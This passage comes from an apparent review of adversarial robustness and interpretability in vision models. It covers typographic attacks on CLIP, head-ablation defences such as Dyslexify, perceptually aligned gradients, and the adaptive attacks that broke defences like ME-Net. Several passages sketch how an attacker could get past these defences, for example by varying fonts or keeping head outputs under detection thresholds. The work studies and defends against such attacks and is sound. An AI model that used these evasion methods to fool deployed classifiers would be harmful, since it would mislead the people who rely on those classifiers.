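In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) added a wrong class name at a random place in photographs from 100 ImageNet classes. This lowered the accuracy of a mid-sized CLIP model from 79.8% to 51.9%.

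### Switching off the heads that read

Hufe and colleagues also found a defence, which is the best evidence in this section for using knowledge of internal features. CLIP's image encoder is a vision transformer, in which components called attention heads copy information from the image patches into an extra vector, the class token, that collects information about the whole image. Linear probes on the class token could barely identify the written word in the early layers, but their accuracy rose sharply in the second half of the network and passed 99% at the end. Information about the object built up gradually.

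To find the heads responsible, they placed text along the bottom of 10,000 photographs and measured where each head directed its attention. For one photograph, a head's score is

$$\frac{\sum_{t \in \text{text}} A_t}{\sum_t A_t},$$

where $A_t$ is the attention that the class token gives to patch $t$ through that head. If the text covers 2 of 14 rows, a head that spreads its attention evenly scores about 0.14. A few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored far above the rest.

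The method starts with the highest-scoring head and works down the list, switching off each head whose removal improves accuracy on photographs with misleading text. It stops before accuracy on ordinary photographs falls by one percentage point, or after ten heads in a row don't help. In five CLIP models, this removed at most 10.1% of the heads. These heads causally affect the attack. The written word had less influence on the answer when Hufe and colleagues reduced the attention the heads gave to patches, and more when they increased it.

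The defence, which needs no retraining, raised accuracy on the ImageNet photographs with added words by 17 to 22 points. Accuracy on the unaltered photographs changed by less than one point, although one model lost 1.7 points at recognising aircraft and 1.2 at recognising food. In a CLIP model for diagnosing skin lesions, misleading text cut accuracy by up to 22%, and the defence recovered up to 19.3%.

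Liu and colleagues used sparse features to choose the heads. They trained a dictionary of features for each head and looked at the images that activated each one. A feature for Siamese cats has activating images that look alike, while a feature for the lettering "Tamron" has images that share little except the writing. One of their scores measures this as the average similarity between the CLIP vectors $e_i$ of a feature's $N$ activating images:

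$$\frac{1}{N(N-1)} \sum_{i \ne j} \cos(e_i, e_j).$$

Heads whose features score unusually low probably respond to text. A second score uses gradients to measure how much a feature depends on patches that contain text. In the late layers, the two scores mostly identified the same heads.

The table shows average accuracy over five CLIP models. The middle columns are for existing collections of images with misleading text, and the last column is for a set that Liu and colleagues made with an image-editing model. Defense-Prefix, an earlier method, learns an extra word to put before each class name.

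| Defence | Ordinary photographs | RTA-100 | Disentangling | PAINT | Edited photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 70.9% | 71.4% |
| Sparse features, always on | 81.1% | 70.8% | 75.8% | 71.6% | 76.7% |
| Sparse features, when needed | 81.2% | 69.4% | 73.0% | 70.5% | 76.2% |

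The sparse-feature rows use the gradient score. The method in the last row switches off a chosen head only when its output is unusually large compared with its output on text-free images. This helps most with the models that are damaged when heads are switched off permanently. It reduced the largest loss on ordinary photographs from 2.9 points to 0.4. The comparison with Dyslexify is less clear than it looks in the table, because Hufe and colleagues reported better figures when they used more data, including 72.2% on PAINT.

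Removing heads makes the model worse at using text that is meant to be there, which accuracy on objects doesn't measure. Hufe and colleagues recommend removal where the risk of manipulation outweighs the value of reading text. Removal also protects only the class token. Systems such as LLaVA, which connects an image encoder to a language model, use the patch vectors too, so the written word can still reach the language model.

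Hufe and colleagues did not test an adaptive attack. They considered it infeasible because adding text is not differentiable, but that rules out only gradient-based attacks. An attacker could try many fonts, sizes and positions and keep whatever still fools the defended model, much as Square Attack does with coloured squares. With the conditional defence, the attacker could also look for text that changes the answer while keeping each head's output below its threshold.

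The method works because written words reach the class token mainly through a small group of heads, and the defender knows in advance that text is the threat. A small pixel perturbation isn't limited to a fixed set of heads. An attacker with the weights can compute the gradient through the roughly 90% of heads that remain active, including those that recognise objects. The defender can't switch those off because the classifier needs them to work.

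## Does interpretability bring robustness, or only follow from it?

The defences described so far try to use features that people can interpret to make a network robust. The evidence is better for the reverse, that training a network to resist attacks makes it easier to interpret. That doesn't imply that making a network interpretable will make it robust.

"Interpretable" also has several meanings in this research. It can mean that the network's gradients look meaningful when displayed as images, that single neurons have roles people can name, or that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) recovers features people can name. A network could have one of these properties without the others. Most of the evidence is about gradients.

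### What people can recognise in a robust network

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, compared ordinary and adversarially trained networks on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and a version of ImageNet with a few broad classes. They computed the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel and displayed it as an image, only clipping extreme values and rescaling. The ordinary networks' gradients looked like noise, while those of the adversarially trained networks followed edges and other visible parts of the object.

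In one experiment, PGD attacks used perturbation budgets much larger than those used in training. The attacks produced noisy copies of the original photographs when run against an ordinary network, but often produced images that people could mistake for another class when run against a robust one. Researchers say a network has perceptually aligned gradients if following them makes an image look to people like the target class.

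A toy task in the same paper, similar to the earlier example of brightness and faint stripes, suggests why robust training might have this effect. Each input has one strong feature, which matches the label 95% of the time, and many weak features, which together predict the label better but can be reversed by a small attack. A linear classifier's gradient is its list of weights, so the most accurate classifier's gradient is spread over all the weak features, while the robust classifier's gradient is concentrated on the strong one.

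Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, examined the internal activations of ResNet-50 networks trained with and without ℓ2 adversarial training. Starting from one photograph, $x_1$, they changed its pixels to bring its penultimate-layer activations close to those of another, $x_2$, as Ilyas and colleagues did to rebuild training images. With an ordinary network, the result usually still looked like $x_1$, even though its activations nearly matched those of $x_2$. With a robust network, the result looked like $x_2$, even when $x_2$ came from a class absent from the training data. When they limited how much the pixels could change, the robust network's activations stayed far from the target until the limit was much larger than the one used in adversarial training.

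This difference matters for defences that inspect activations. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* describes a detector that adds noise to an image and checks whether its logits change unusually, with a claimed detection rate of 71.4% on CIFAR-10. An attack that copied the logits of an ordinary image from another class always fooled the classifier, and the detector caught 17% of these images. Averaging the attack over random noise cut the detection rate to 0%. The attack would probably fail against a robust classifier, whose logits are hard to copy.

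Engstrom and colleagues also tested single neurons in the penultimate layer by changing an image to raise one neuron's activation as far as possible. In the ordinary network, the resulting images looked meaningless or hardly differed from the starting image. In the robust network, each neuron produced a recognisable pattern, such as stripes or red limbs, whether the starting image was a photograph or noise. The same patterns appeared in the test photographs that activated that neuron most. They could also add stripes to a photograph and keep the rest of it recognisable by stopping the process early.

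This test, which follows the gradient to find an image that strongly activates a neuron, may make ordinary neurons look harder to interpret than they are. Suppose a neuron responds to stripes in ordinary photographs, but faint noise can also activate it strongly. The search will find the noise, because that takes smaller changes to the pixels, and the neuron will seem to have no role that people can name. Robust training could make the resulting image recognisable just by stopping noise from activating the neuron. The test therefore shows that robust neurons are harder to activate with meaningless patterns, but gives less information about whether their roles on ordinary photographs are easier to name.

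Judgements of what looks meaningful are also informal. The 2020 review *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* points out that claims about robust networks resembling human vision rest mostly on visualisations, and calls for a more formal study. Tsipras and colleagues described their gradient experiments as exploratory.

All of these experiments used convolutional networks from 2019 or earlier, so it is unclear whether the result holds for the large vision transformers that lead the ImageNet ranking in 2026. The one comparison here that includes a transformer is discouraging. Ganz, Kawar and Elad adversarially trained a small transformer from scratch on CIFAR-10, and its gradients were less clearly aligned than those of a transformer they trained directly for alignment.

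### Why robust networks have meaningful gradients

Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found that networks defended by randomised smoothing have aligned gradients, as adversarially trained networks do. This suggests that the alignment comes from robustness itself rather than from adversarial training in particular.

Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?*, offer an explanation. Natural images fill only a small part of the space of possible images, and researchers often model that part as a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. A small step along the surface gives another plausible image, such as a dog with slightly longer ears, while a step off it adds something photographs don't contain, such as faint static.

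Let $f(x)$ be the classifier's output for one class, with gradient $g$, and split $g$ into a part along the surface and a part $g_{\text{off}}$ perpendicular to it. A small change $u$ in the pixels changes the output by about $g^\top u$. If $u$ is random Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|g\|^2$. If only the perpendicular part of the noise, $u_{\text{off}}$, is added, the average squared change is $\sigma^2\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2$. For very small noise, therefore,

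$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u_{\text{off}}) - f(x))^2\big]}{\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x+u) - f(x))^2\big]} = \frac{\|g_{\text{off}}\|^2}{\|g\|^2}.$$

The left side measures how sensitive the network is to off-surface noise, and the right side measures how much of its gradient points off the surface. If one is small, the other is too, so a network that is insensitive to this noise has gradients that look like changes to real images.

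A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values. If the surface has 100 dimensions, a gradient in a random direction would have about 97% of its squared length off the surface, so it would look like noise.

Robust training usually penalises sensitivity equally in every direction. Telling dogs from cats requires some sensitivity along the surface, but sensitivity off the surface does little for accuracy on natural images. Removing off-surface sensitivity therefore raises the classification loss less, so it should go first. Srinivas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with ResNet18 networks, using an autoencoder to estimate the surface. As they strengthened the robust training, off-surface sensitivity fell steadily while on-surface sensitivity stayed about the same. With still stronger training, on-surface sensitivity also fell, and accuracy dropped sharply.

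In one experiment, researchers measured alignment by comparing each network's gradients with those of a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. Alignment rose with robustness, peaked at an intermediate level and then declined. The most heavily regularised networks, which barely respond to any change in their input, had poorly aligned gradients. Greater robustness therefore does not reliably bring better alignment, although this is the direction of the link with the most evidence.

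The surface alone doesn't explain why gradients highlight the object, because changing the grass behind a dog also gives a plausible photograph. Srinivas and colleagues argue that an ideal classifier would ignore parts of the image that carry no information about the class, and that robust networks come closer to this. They added a letter "A" to MNIST digits as a distraction, and found that a robust network was much less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit. The difference was smaller in an ordinary network.

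Srinivas and colleagues acknowledge they have not rigorously proved that robust training removes off-surface sensitivity first. Their theorem also implies little about adversarial robustness, because it concerns the gradient's direction and not its length. Suppose two nearly linear classifiers have the same perfectly aligned gradient direction, and each gives "dog" a lead of 0.5 over "cat". If the gradient of that lead has length 5 in the first classifier and 0.5 in the second, removing the lead requires an ℓ2 change to the image of about 0.1 in the first and 1 in the second. An attack within the usual CIFAR-10 limit of 0.5 could therefore change the first classifier's answer but not the second's.

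### Training for meaningful gradients

Fort and Lakshminarayanan based their self-ensemble defence on what they call the Interpretability-Robustness Hypothesis, which is that a network will resist attacks if attacks on it usually produce changes that people can understand.

The most direct test comes from Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022), in *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?* They trained networks to have aligned gradients without showing them any attacked images, by minimising

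$$L(x, y) + \lambda \sum_{c} \big(1 - \cos(\nabla_x f_c(x),\, g_c(x))\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second compares the gradient for every class $c$ with a target direction $g_c(x)$ that should make the image look more like that class. In three versions, the target pointed from the image towards one fixed picture of the class, the average of all its pictures, or the most similar picture in a sample. A fourth took its targets from a diffusion model, subtracting the direction that makes a noisy image more realistic in general from the direction that makes it a more realistic member of class $c$. This leaves the part of the direction that is specific to the class.

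The table gives their results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 0.5 | Robust accuracy, ℓ∞ 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.61% | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Aligned to one picture | 79.46% | 46.63% | 13.50% |
| Aligned to class average | 81.41% | 47.25% | 11.24% |
| Aligned to nearest picture | 80.65% | 42.12% | 7.51% |
| Aligned to diffusion model | 78.56% | 55.39% | 23.97% |
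| Adversarial, ℓ2 | 86.79% | 60.82% | 19.63% |
| Adversarial, ℓ∞ | 82.49% | 56.57% | 37.59% |

Aligned gradients came with robustness here, and increasing $\lambda$ improved both alignment and robust accuracy. On STL, which has only 5,000 training images, the diffusion version reached 43.53% robust accuracy at 4/255, compared with 28.30% for ℓ∞ adversarial training. It did less well on harder tasks such as CIFAR-100 at 8/255, where its robust accuracy was 8.24%, compared with 14.63% for ℓ∞ adversarial training.

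The adversarially trained networks in this comparison are far from the best available. The record for robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 is 73.71%, about three times that of the diffusion version. Alignment may be more useful as an addition to adversarial training. When Ganz and colleagues added their loss to TRADES, a variant of adversarial training, robust accuracy at 8/255 rose from 43.54% to 45.78% and clean accuracy rose by 1.55 points.

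AutoAttack is a fairly strong test for these networks, because they differ from ordinary ones only in their training and have no random or non-differentiable parts. Ganz and colleagues also ran several other standard attacks, and the diffusion version was more robust than ℓ2 adversarial training to most of them. But the method shapes the gradients at the training images, so it would be useful to also test an attack designed to account for this.

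I think this is the best evidence that interpretability can bring robustness, but it doesn't show that the gradients help because they are meaningful. Even the blurry class-average targets gave 47.25% robust accuracy against ℓ2 attacks. Any smooth target direction might give a similar benefit by suppressing the network's response to fine noise. On a vision transformer, the simple targets gave at most 15.47% against the same attacks and the diffusion targets gave 61.02%, so target quality can matter a great deal. But a better target could help because it carries more information about the images, whether or not people find it meaningful.

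### Meaningful perturbations without robustness

The self-ensemble defence is a counterexample to the hypothesis that motivated it. When an attack starts from a blank image and can change it without limit, it produces an image with features of the target class. Yet Zhang and colleagues used adaptive attacks to cut the defence's robust accuracy at 8/255 to 11% on CIFAR-10. They found that some of the successful perturbations were interpretable, including one that changed the label from "cat" to "dog" and resembled a dog when magnified, while others showed nothing recognisable.

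The aligned gradients do not rule out gradient masking. They had seemed to, because an attack needs useful gradients to draw a cat, and Tsipras and colleagues made a similar argument about adversarially trained networks. But drawing a cat takes large changes to the image, while robust accuracy depends on small ones. Zhang and colleagues plotted the self-ensemble's loss, averaged over its random noise, and found a fairly stable slope over long distances with small spikes over short ones. With a network like this, an unlimited attack can follow the slope to a picture of a cat, while an attack limited to 8/255 can still miss the adversarial examples within that range.

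An earlier defence, *ME-Net* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2019), had already shown the same combination. It deletes random pixels from an image and fills in the gaps with matrix estimation, a method for recovering a table of numbers from some of its entries. The method works if the table is close to low-rank, meaning that all its rows are approximately mixtures of a few patterns. For most CIFAR-10 images, fewer than five such patterns capture 90% of the variation, measured by squared singular values. Yang and colleagues argued that people classify images by this global structure, and that the deletion destroys the more local structure of a perturbation.

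In its first tests, ME-Net classified 91.8% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under PGD perturbations transferred from another network, compared with 7.6% for an ordinary network and 64.2% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Yang and colleagues also reported record results under white-box attacks with BPDA when they combined ME-Net with adversarial training. According to Zhang and colleagues, later adaptive attacks showed that ME-Net has low robustness on CIFAR-10, although its perturbations are interpretable.

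The two defences may share a cause. ME-Net's reconstruction tends to keep any pattern that is close to low-rank, including one an attacker adds. For instance, a faint vertical band is the same in every row, so ME-Net can restore it from the remaining pixels. The self-ensemble's low-resolution copies tend to keep coarse shapes. Both filters block noise-like perturbations, so the attacks that get through are more regular and may look more meaningful, but they don't have to be much larger.

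A perturbation can look meaningful because of how the attacker searches for it. Fort and Lakshminarayanan wrote the perturbation as a sum of layers at different resolutions and optimised all of them together. Against ordinary pre-trained classifiers and CLIP, this produced recognisable pictures of the target class instead of noise. Each value in a coarse layer controls many pixels, so the search builds large shapes quickly. A standard attack fools these same networks with noise, so changing the search made the attacks interpretable without making the networks more robust.

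### What would show that interpretability helps

Adversarial training changes many things about a network at once, and any of them could accompany robustness without causing it. For example, robust networks tend to have lower clean accuracy, but there is no reason to expect that lowering a network's accuracy would make it robust.

A convincing experiment would make a network more interpretable by some method other than robust training, then attack it adaptively. Ganz and colleagues have done the first part for gradients. The missing control is a network trained with the same loss towards targets that are equally smooth but don't resemble anything recognizable. The two networks should have similar clean accuracy and gradient length. If they were equally robust, smoothness would explain the result.

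The evidence so far is less encouraging for neurons. Dong and colleagues found that the neurons that looked most like object detectors on ordinary photographs were the ones whose activations matched the attacker's label. Concept bottlenecks, which give each score a name by design, did not reliably make classifiers more robust.

Selecting features by how well they predict the class has worked in a very simple case. Tsipras and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell fives from sevens using only the pixels that correlated relatively strongly with the label. The classifier was robust without adversarial training, and adding less correlated pixels raised clean accuracy but lowered robustness. Strongly predictive features may often be ones that people recognise, but this method did not require anyone to recognise them.

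The link between robustness and interpretability needs a separate test for sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. Gorton and Lewis found that SAEs reconstruct the activations of robust networks more accurately, which they took as a sign of less superposition. Less superposition would make the features easier to separate, but not necessarily easier to name, since Chiaburu and colleagues found no correlation between standard SAE quality measures and whether a feature's inferred meaning predicted its activations. Researchers would have to measure how well people can name the features of ordinary and robust networks, then check whether training for nameable features improves robust accuracy.
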